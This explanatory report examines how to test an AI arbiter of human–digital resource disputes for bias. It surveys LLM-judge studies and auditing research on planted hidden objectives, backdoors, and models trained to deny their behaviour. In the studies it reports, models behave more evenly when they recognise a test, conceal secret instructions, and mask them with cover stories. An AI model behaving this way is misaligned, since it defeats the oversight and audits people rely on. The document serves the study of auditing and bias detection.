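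Critics objected that the answers depend on the wording. The question presented each option as an "observation" and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model might therefore treat an option as news and judge what else would be true in a world where that news arrived. When one critic reworded the question and repeated the comparisons of nationalities and religions, GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker. Preferences between AIs and humans might or might not weaken in the same way.

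Other readers thought the step from fitted curves to a claim about trading lives was too long, and the formula shows why it is delicate. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is

exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

Suppose the difference between b₁ and b₂ is 0.23. If a is 1, one unit of the first good is worth about 1.26 units of the second. If a is 0.1, it is worth about 10 units. When a is small, the model's choices hardly respond to amounts, so a model that mostly ignores the amounts in the question can seem to hold extreme views about how many human lives an AI is worth.

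The largest models' choices were largely consistent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But a preference that is consistent under one wording can disappear under another. It might also have no effect on a ruling, where the arbiter has an agreed rule and evidence to apply.

### Models as judges and allocators

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The case had four versions. The precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference. They gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times.

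GPT-4o generally followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The human judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Other models largely showed the same pattern.

The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. The researchers could detect its influence only because they had changed the defendant and kept the law the same. Parties to a resource dispute would likewise learn little about an arbiter's impartiality by checking whether its written reasons sounded neutral.

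The experiment covered only one dispute, and repeated runs of one model are not comparable to the opinions of many judges. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent because the full texts were too long for it. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so nationality changed along with remorse. If an arbiter ruled differently on two such versions, nobody could tell which change caused the difference.

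*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied how models judge the division of resources. In the standard case, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. The model plays one pirate, is told what each item is worth to it and which items it receives, and answers whether its share is acceptable. In other versions, it decides whether to exchange its share for another pirate's. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who answered the same questions.

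The experiment used several formal standards of fairness. A division is envy-free if no pirate values another's share above their own, and proportional if each of the four pirates values their own share at a quarter or more of the total. Most models were more likely than people to accept envy-free divisions and less likely to accept divisions that met only weaker standards. When an exchange would benefit both pirates, the models made it over 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Most models never made an exchange that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did.

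The form of the question had a large effect. People treated their share as fair in 73% of cases when asked whether it was acceptable, but in only 31% when they had the chance to exchange it. The rate also fell for one model, Phi-4-14B, from 63% to 26%, but rose for another, DeepSeek-R1, from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model was shown only its own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, its reasoning was mostly about whether it had received a quarter of the value. When it could exchange its share, its reasoning was usually about only its own gain.

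These models judged as parties, and a model dividing resources between others might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a question's wording can determine which rule an arbiter applies. Even an arbiter that treated humans and digital minds alike might divide the same electricity differently if asked "Would either side prefer the other's share?" instead of "Is 30% acceptable for the digital side?" The parties should therefore agree on the question as well as the rule.

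### Order, length and self-preference

A model's answer can also depend on which option comes first. In the runs Żatuchin examined, one model chose the first text 11% of the time and another chose it 92% of the time. In the median run, order alone determined the answer on 40% of the items.

Such habits can hide a bias. In an example from the preprint by Laurito and colleagues, a model picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the other 20% of cases it picks the AI text nine times out of ten. When each pair is shown in both orders, the AI text wins 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference. Żatuchin therefore also calculated the AI text's share of wins using only the items on which a model chose the same text in both orders. This changed the share by 15 percentage points on average, and by 42 in one case.

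If the same party is always listed first, an effect of order can also look like bias toward that party. Suppose one claim entitles its holder to 0.58 of a resource and the other to 0.42, but the arbiter gives humans an extra 0.02 and whichever party is listed first an extra 0.05. The table gives the human share in each version of the case.

| | Humans listed first | Digital side listed first |
|---|---|---|
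| Humans make the stronger claim | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Humans make the weaker claim | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Bias from the swap test | 0.07 | −0.03 |

A tester who always listed the humans first would find more than three times the true bias, and one who always listed them second would find a bias in the wrong direction. Averaging the two results gives the true bias of 0.02, so each case needs four versions instead of two.

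Newer models are much less sensitive to order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had models judge which of two answers was better, then exchanged the answers' positions. To avoid counting randomness as bias, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same question again. After this subtraction, the exchange changed 37% and 21% of verdicts in two models from 2024, and at most 6% in five models from 2026.

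Lukassen and colleagues also found order bias in all eight of the typed decision models they tested. These newer judges give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Most of the eight are language models that developers have retrained for the purpose. The experiment could not show whether the retraining, the form of the question or the missing explanation caused the bias. But if a developer turned a language model into an arbiter that outputs only shares, the parties should not assume that the original model's test results still applied.

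Length is another common influence. Laurito and colleagues found that model-written paper abstracts were at first two or three times as long as the human ones, so they asked the models for a similar word count. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length by padding an answer with unnecessary words. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward padding, but all five of the 2026 language models penalised it. A tester can limit both submissions to the same length, and can also pad each in turn to see whether the ruling changes.

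A tester needs to make such changes to both sides. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and found that the typed decision models penalised them. When the citation was on the worse answer, the median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, so a tester who tried only that version would have thought the citations helped. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell by more, from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models.

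In a dispute over resources, an arbiter that penalised emotional writing would put humans at a disadvantage if they wrote more emotionally than digital minds. A swap test would miss this if the tester moved the text along with the claim, because the penalty would move with the emotional text to the digital party. The tester should also try neutral and emotional versions of the same claim for each party.

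Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, might worry the human side if the arbiter and the digital party came from the same model. Żatuchin looked for it in Laurito and colleagues' data by arranging the five writers and five choosers in a grid. After allowing for how much all the choosers liked each writer and how much each chooser liked AI text in general, he checked whether models still favoured their own writing. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more, but not a smaller one.

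Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found conflicting evidence in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a study of models that screen job applications. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reported that models preferred their own résumés to those by humans or other models, with a self-preference of 68% to 88%. Later versions revised those figures. If Żatuchin's result holds more widely, choosing an arbiter from a different developer would do little to protect the human side, because models from several developers share a preference for AI writing.

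A developer could correct the arbiter's output instead of removing these influences from the cases. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence until it matches human preferences within many groups of cases, such as those where one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. The method reduced known biases and improved accuracy. However, it uses human raters' preferences as the standard of correctness. In a dispute between humans and digital minds, this would let the human side define what counts as unbiased, so the two sides would first have to agree on a set of correct rulings.

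### Building a test set for an arbiter

None of the experiments above tested how a model would rule on a dispute between a human claimant and a digital one. Mazeika and colleagues came closest, but they asked about preferences, with no evidence to weigh or rule to apply. The other results do not establish which side an arbiter would be likely to favour. Models have preferred AI writing but also marked down text with an AI label, and the pattern that Bo and colleagues found changed within two years. The parties would need to test the arbiter they planned to use, and retest it whenever the developer changed it.

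The parties could start with cases whose facts might be true of either side. Suppose a drought reduces a region's electricity supply, and two groups of 200 ask for the same 500 megawatt-hours. One wants to finish a training course before its certificates expire, and the other wants to keep a public archive open. Neither group would suffer permanent harm if it lost. In one version, the humans want to finish the course and the digital minds want to keep the archive open. In the other, they swap claims.

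The tester would then vary the order of the parties, their names and the format of the file. A useful version would call them only "Party A" and "Party B", as Bo and colleagues did with their two algorithms. If the arbiter gives the archive 45% in that version, 45% when humans run it and 40% when digital minds do, it is probably penalising the digital side rather than rewarding the human one.

Two assignments of the claims, two orders, three sets of names and two formats make 24 versions of each case. With 200 cases, the arbiter would give 4,800 rulings. These provide only 200 independent pairs, because all the versions of a case concern the same dispute. The testers could reduce the number of rulings to 800 by choosing the names and format at random for each case and running only the four combinations of claim assignment and order.

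The same cases can be used to check whether the arbiter's rulings are logically consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for decisions that humans cannot mark as right or wrong. Even without knowing the right answer, a tester can see that two answers contradict each other. In one of their examples, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. Similar checks for a resource arbiter might include these:

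| What the tester does | What a consistent arbiter does |
|---|---|
| Asks for the human share, then separately for the digital share | Gives answers that add up to 100% |
| Increases one side's need and changes nothing else | Does not reduce that side's share |
| States the same amount in kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours | Gives the same shares |
| Compares three claims in pairs | Ranks A above C if it ranks A above B and B above C |

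An arbiter could pass all these checks and still be biased. If it added 0.10 to every human share, its rulings would still be consistent, and only exchanging the parties would reveal the problem. A failed check might show carelessness rather than favouritism, but testers can detect favouritism by comparing the results for the two sides. For example, adding the same need to each side's claim in turn might raise the human share by six points but the digital share by only three.

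The parties should agree on how to analyse the results before they see any, because otherwise each side could honestly defend whichever analysis suited it. In Żatuchin's study, for example, the models' preference for their own writing looked highly significant when every choice was treated as a separate piece of evidence. Żatuchin rejected that analysis because the results varied between combinations of writer and chooser far more than it allowed for. When he treated each combination as one piece of evidence, he found no significant effect.

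The agreement should also state how large a bias has to be before it counts. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if they were confident that a cue changed at least 5% of its verdicts beyond chance. They acknowledged that this limit was a matter of judgement and also reported results for limits of 2% and 10%.

A developer that knew the test cases in advance could train the arbiter to rule evenly on them, so each side should contribute some cases in secret. Before the test, each side could publish a cryptographic hash of its file, a short code that anyone can recompute later to confirm that nobody has altered the text. A side could not gain much by writing cases with stronger arguments for itself, because exchanging the parties gives the same arguments to its opponent. But it could concentrate on subjects where it expected the arbiter to rule against it. Such cases are useful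 for finding faults but would skew an estimate of the average bias, so the testers should report the results for each side's cases separately from those for a jointly agreed sample. The arbiter's operator will see the secret cases when they arrive, so the parties need new ones for every test.

### When the arbiter recognises a test

A capable arbiter might realise that a case was invented and rule more carefully than it would in a real dispute. This could happen even without a secret plan to favour one side, if training had rewarded even-handed answers to test questions.

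Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. Some models' written reasoning included remarks that a situation looked artificial, and in some experiments models behaved better when they seemed to identify the situation as a test. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it took the situation as real.

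Swap tests are especially easy for an arbiter to recognise because the cases come in near-identical pairs and the two sides are too well matched. Real disputes rarely involve two groups of exactly 200. The testers can run each version in a separate session so that the arbiter never sees both, and they can add the irrelevant details and untidy evidence that real files contain. They can then ask another capable model to tell the test cases from real ones, because if that model succeeds, the arbiter probably could too.

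An arbiter that recognises some of the tests can appear less biased than it is. Suppose it gives humans an extra 0.04 in real disputes but rules impartially whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises three quarters of the test pairs, the average measured bias is only 0.01. The testers would then need 16 times as many pairs to have the same chance of detecting the bias as they would if the arbiter recognised none.

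One remedy is to mix test cases into the docket, the list of disputes waiting for a ruling. They would arrive through the same channel and in the same format as real disputes, at times when real disputes might arrive. If 10,000 real cases came in each year, 200 pairs of test cases would add 400 more, or about 4% of the total. The testers could also compare the results with those of an announced test. If the arbiter were noticeably more even-handed in the announced test, the parties would have reason to distrust its good behaviour there.

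Using a real dispute as half of each pair would be even better. The arbiter would rule on the real case, and some weeks later the testers would submit the same case with the parties exchanged. Even if the arbiter recognised every exchanged case and ruled impartially on it, half of the bias would remain visible. For example, suppose humans deserved 0.58 in the real case but received 0.62, then received the correct 0.42 in the exchanged case. The formula would give 0.02, half of the actual bias of 0.04. To hide the bias completely, the arbiter would have to give the humans 0.04 too little in the exchanged case. It could do this only if it remembered or could reconstruct its earlier ruling.

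Someone would have to stop the test rulings from taking effect without revealing to the arbiter which cases were tests. Hiding the tests is easier if the arbiter decides only from the documents it receives. An arbiter that could consult public records or question witnesses might discover that a power station in the file did not exist, or that the parties' roles were reversed in the real dispute.

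## Experiments that look for planted biases inside a model

A swap test can catch a bias only in the cases that testers think to write, and an arbiter that recognises the test may rule more evenly than usual. An auditor with white-box access can also use interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside the arbiter while it works on a case. It is hard to know how well these methods would expose a hidden loyalty, because when auditors find none in an ordinary model, they may have missed it or it may not exist.

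Researchers avoid this problem by planting the disposition themselves. They train a model to favour something, then train it to deny that it does. Auditors who don't know what the researchers planted then carry out a value audit, an investigation of what the model is disposed to favour. The researchers compare the auditors' report with the disposition they planted. The experiments below used chatbots and software agents, with planted dispositions that ranged from flattery to loyalty to Russia. None involved an arbiter or a dispute between humans and digital minds.

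### How auditors read and alter internal activity

A language model represents each word or word fragment in a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, because both carry information that is hard to decode.

A probe is a formula for detecting one piece of information in a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a coefficient and adds the results into a score. To make one for an arbiter, an auditor could record its activations on a thousand claims by humans and a thousand by digital minds, then have software choose the coefficients that best separate the two groups. The auditor has to know in advance what to look for. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about which side made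 the claim, and that information may not affect the ruling.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns from a large body of text to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few "features" from a long list. The auditor reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and works out what they have in common. For example, they may all be recipes that contain chocolate. A concept that rarely appears in the training text may have no feature of its own.

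In steering, researchers change a model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. They often average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. They then replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If this alters the behaviour more than adding a random vector of the same size does, the information in v probably helps to cause the behaviour.

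*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's activations into English, built from two further copies of the model. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other produces a reconstruction, ĥ, from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description that omits something important tends to score badly. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

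This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many descriptions contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool produced a description that included a specific source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more often true. If the tool repeatedly produced descriptions of digital minds as untrustworthy from an arbiter's activations, the auditors would have reason to investigate further, but a single such description would be weak evidence.

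The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affected behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but gave it code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description of an activation at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered it with a random vector. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme the model was planning for a poem, worked only about half the time.

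Investigators could check whether an arbiter recognises test cases by reading descriptions of its activations. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected one. But in an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response. A low count of such descriptions would therefore not prove that an arbiter believed the test cases were real disputes.

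### Finding the motive behind a set of odd habits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Developers often train models using a reward model, which is software that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The teams had to work out what these behaviors had in common.

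Three teams could examine both the weights and the training data, and all of them found the motive. Together they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the motive. The sample is small, and because all the successful teams had both kinds of access, the comparison can't show how much each kind contributed.

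Later experiments with AI auditors suggest that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe work by Bricken and colleagues in which the auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as Haiku, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented study. The successful autoencoder may have worked partly as a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the planted bias.

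Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave AI auditors a tool, trained only on general text, that translated Haiku's activations into words. Some auditors found the motive without any training data. Typically, an auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the translation tool's success rate at only 12–15%, though that is four to five times the rate of the alternatives. The tool also did little to help auditors find more of the odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

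### Which tools helped in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, several of which are kinds of favouritism. One is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. A third is hiding coded messages about AI welfare in text that the model treats as synthetic data.

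The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the model not to admit the behaviour. The weaker method trained it on answers with the admissions removed, and the stronger one also penalised the original admissions. This gave four versions of the model for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

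The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a long investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

Three of the extra tools rely on unusual prompts. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain document. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply and has the model finish it. The agent did much better when a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts for these tools, as the table shows.

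| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model's prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

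User sampling worked especially well on the favouritism towards Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could similarly have an arbiter write the parties' submissions, which might echo the examples it learned from.

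White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one such model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But it found the hostility in 15 runs when it used prefilling with a second model's prompts. On models given the stronger training against admissions, the average success rate was more than three points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

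Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for why useful evidence often didn't help the agent. It left good tools unused, never trying plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also followed false leads, because steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have. Finally, it struggled to turn clues into hypotheses. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

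The white-box tools may also have been at a disadvantage because most of them recorded activations while the model answered the same 50 general questions. A loyalty to Russia that appears only in discussions of policy might have been inactive during those answers.

The overall success rates also combine very different results from different models. For models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against admissions, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was generous, since parties who received ten suspicions about their arbiter would still have to work out which, if any, was right. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the success rate does not show how often the agent would accuse an impartial model.

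### Getting a model to reveal what it knows

An arbiter might work out from a submission's style that "Party A" is a digital mind, use that knowledge and deny having it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do something similar. They used questions and answers that suited either a woman or a man, without ever stating the user's gender, and also trained the models to deny knowing it. Each model assumed the same gender for every user, whereas an arbiter would have to work out in each case whether a party was human or digital.

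A small AI auditor tried to guess the gender from the model's answers and the output of one tool. With prefilling or user sampling, it guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. Both methods worked as well on another model, which followed coded instructions and concealed their content. White-box tools also improved on guessing from the answers alone, but by a smaller margin. When an auditor asked a direct question, the model could refuse without drawing on its secret, so its activations often contained no trace of it. Auditors would have a better chance of finding an arbiter's bias with white-box tools if they examined its activations while it decided cases rather than while it answered questions about its loyalties.

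Developers could also train a model to report its own objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with instructions that they told it to conceal. In one, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors and book only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. An arbiter with a secret instruction to favour one side would be in a similar position.

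Without the extra training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. With it, the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. This score combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true. The model falsely admitted to an objective at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. To use this method, auditors would need permission to retrain a copy of the arbiter, but they wouldn't need to interpret its activations. One drawback is that the trained model followed its operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61% of cases, down from 72%.

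The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, not its weights. Li, Phuong and Tan warn that the results might not extend to objectives a model acquires in training, because it may pursue these without being able to describe them. An arbiter that had absorbed a preference for humans from its training data could deny having it without lying. Someone who planted a bias could also give the arbiter a cover story. Li, Phuong and Tan recovered every detail of Claude Sonnet 4's hidden objectives by prefilling, but recovery fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks after they gave the model an innocent objective to mention instead.

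### Why the experiments point to different tools

In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the team without access to the weights and training data failed, whereas in AuditBench the agent did best with tools that needed neither. The tasks differed enough to explain much of this. In AuditBench, the agent had to find out what a model did, which an auditor can often do by provoking the behaviour. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams had to find out why a model did many apparently unrelated things. Anyone could see the chocolate in the model's recipes, but its connection to reward models was in the training documents and the activations.

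AuditBench also offered no way to search the training data, so it did not test one of the resources the three successful teams had. Its auditor was an agent that often ignored or misread its tools, whereas human teams can learn how a tool works and decide what to try next.

Another reason is the way Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. Text completion found 86.6% of them in models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviours. These models had been trained to write documents about their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to write another. Its advantage over chat was much smaller for models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared after the stronger training against admissions.

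"Black-box" access is broader in these studies than in the discussion above, because it can include writing the opening words of the model's answer or removing the chat format. A party that can only submit cases and read rulings can't do either. Li, Phuong and Tan could not use prefilled replies with GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's service did not support them. The party with less access to an arbiter might need to negotiate for these features, which the operator could provide without handing over the weights. They would not be enough for every purpose, since Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

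Black-box methods may also become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern that answers and written reasoning will reveal less because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

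This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on it, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The parties to a dispute over resources therefore can't expect a complete account of how their arbiter reaches its rulings, and would have to agree on narrower questions that auditors can answer.

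### A value audit of an arbiter

Auditors could, for example, test whether the arbiter's rulings depend on which side a claimant belongs to. They could begin with swapped cases in which the side should make no difference, such as the dispute between a training course and a public archive during a drought. Each file would state once, near the beginning, whether Party A consists of humans or digital minds, and would use only "Party A" after that.

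The auditors would record the arbiter's activation at a late mention of "Party A" and train a probe to distinguish the human versions from the digital ones. The probe can't succeed by relying on the word "human", because the words at that point are the same in both versions, or by relying on the type of claim, because each claim appears equally often on both sides. The auditors would then try the probe on disputes over other resources, and on real submissions that don't identify their authors. If it could still distinguish the sides, removing the labels would not have hidden from the arbiter which side was human and which was digital.

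Next, they would suppress the information and ask for the rulings again. Let d be a direction of length one along which the human and digital activations differ. The product h · d measures how far an activation h extends in that direction, and m is the average of this product over both sides. The auditors replace h with

h − (h · d − m) d.

Suppose h · d averages 3 for human claimants and −1 for digital ones, so m is 1. After the replacement, h · d is 1 for every claimant, and the arbiter can no longer use this direction to tell human claimants from digital ones. The auditors would make the same change at every later point in the file, then repeat the procedure with a random direction for comparison.

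Suppose the swap test gives a bias of 0.04 before the change, 0.01 after it, and 0.04 with the random direction. Information about the claimants' side then probably causes about three quarters of the bias. The auditors could check this by exchanging the values, so that human claimants get −1 and digital ones get 3. If d represents the side, the bias should move towards the digital minds. The auditors would also need to confirm that the arbiter still ruled sensibly on other matters, because an edit that damaged its reasoning could change the rulings for reasons unrelated to the parties.

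A change in the rulings does not by itself show favouritism, because an arbiter sometimes needs to know whether a party is human or digital. For example, the parties may have agreed that humans will always receive enough power to heat their homes, and digital minds enough to preserve their stored memories. If the auditors suppressed the information about sides, an impartial arbiter might apply the wrong guarantee or none at all. In such cases, the auditors should compare the rulings made before they suppressed the information with what the agreement requires. The original test avoids this problem by using cases where the agreed rule makes a party's side irrelevant.

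Even there, the arbiter may be inferring that the parties' needs differ because one is human and the other digital. It may assume, for example, that a digital mind can resume from a saved copy after a power cut. Translating the arbiter's activations into text could suggest such an assumption. The auditors could then state in both versions of the case that it doesn't hold, and check whether the bias disappears.

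If suppression changes nothing, the side may have no effect on the rulings, or the auditors may have missed the relevant information. The arbiter may represent the side in more than one way. To check, the auditors can train a new probe on the altered activations. If it can still distinguish the sides, some of the information has survived. The auditors may also have looked in the wrong layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their translation tool on a layer just before the middle of Haiku, it detected the hidden motive, but a tool for a layer two thirds of the way through detected only individual habits. And if a hidden loyalty depends on a particular phrase, suppressing the side in files without that phrase won't reveal it.

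The parties could estimate how much a clean result is worth by planting biases in copies of the arbiter. They might make 20 copies that favour one side or the other and leave 20 unaltered, then ask auditors who don't know which are which to examine all 40. Suppose the auditors flag 16 of the biased copies and 2 of the unaltered ones. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the real arbiter was biased, and who then learned that the auditors had not flagged it, should lower that estimate to

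(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

If the auditors caught 22% of the biased copies, about the average success rate on the hardest AuditBench models, the estimate would fall only to 18%. This trial assumes that the unaltered copies are unbiased, but the parties are trying to find out whether that is true. If the original arbiter is biased, the flags on those copies may not be false alarms. The parties could reduce this problem by asking the auditors to identify what training had added to each copy.

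### Planted biases and unplanned ones

The calculation also assumes that the real arbiter's bias would be as easy to find as the planted ones, but there are reasons to think it would be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow subject alters only a small and readable part of its activity, whereas a bias that emerges gradually might be more diffuse. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, where white-box tools did unrealistically well on a model trained to conceal a secret word because the training had skewed its activations towards the secret in general. After they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples, the tools' advantage shrank.

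Auditors can sometimes exploit such traces by comparing a model with the version that existed before the extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with individual neurons, small computing units inside the model that can serve as detectors without further training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. For an arbiter, it could reveal a bias that a developer added while turning a general model into a judge, but not one that the general model already had. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. A developer who reported removing a bias might also have only hidden it.

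In other respects an unplanned bias could be easier to find. The models in AuditBench were trained not to admit their behaviour, and nobody would have trained an arbiter not to admit a bias that nobody intended. Even with that training, many planted behaviours were visible, and the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chatting with the models. If an unplanned bias affected ordinary rulings, a swap test might expose it before anyone looked inside the model. A bias that someone planted to win a dispute could be harder to find than an unplanned bias or the behaviours in AuditBench, since its builder could test the arbiter against the published tools and keep retraining it until they missed the bias.

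Some evidence suggests that the tools can help explain unplanned faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text, they found that, well before it began to reply, it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In this case the researchers already knew where to look because of the strange replies. Auditors of an arbiter would have a similar starting point if a swap test had revealed a bias, but much less to guide them if it had found none.

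## Records of how the arbiter was trained

An arbiter may have a hidden loyalty that no audit of the finished model could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain models can give them a hidden disposition that no feasible test will detect, even if the testers have the complete weights and training data.

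This strong result covers two simple types of model. One uses random Fourier features: it passes its input through randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. Neither is much like a language model. A weaker result covers every type of model, but only against auditors with black-box access. Even if these auditors can query both the original and altered models, they cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ.

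A disposition that a model learned from examples may be easier to uncover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied hidden conditions that reach a model only through the labels on its training examples. For an arbiter, the labels would be the rulings in a set of sample cases. Kaneko proved that an auditor who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the developer used, can reconstruct the condition by running the same training on those examples. If a condition is too hard for the auditor to learn this way, it is also too hard to teach the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no hidden condition both worked and resisted reconstruction.

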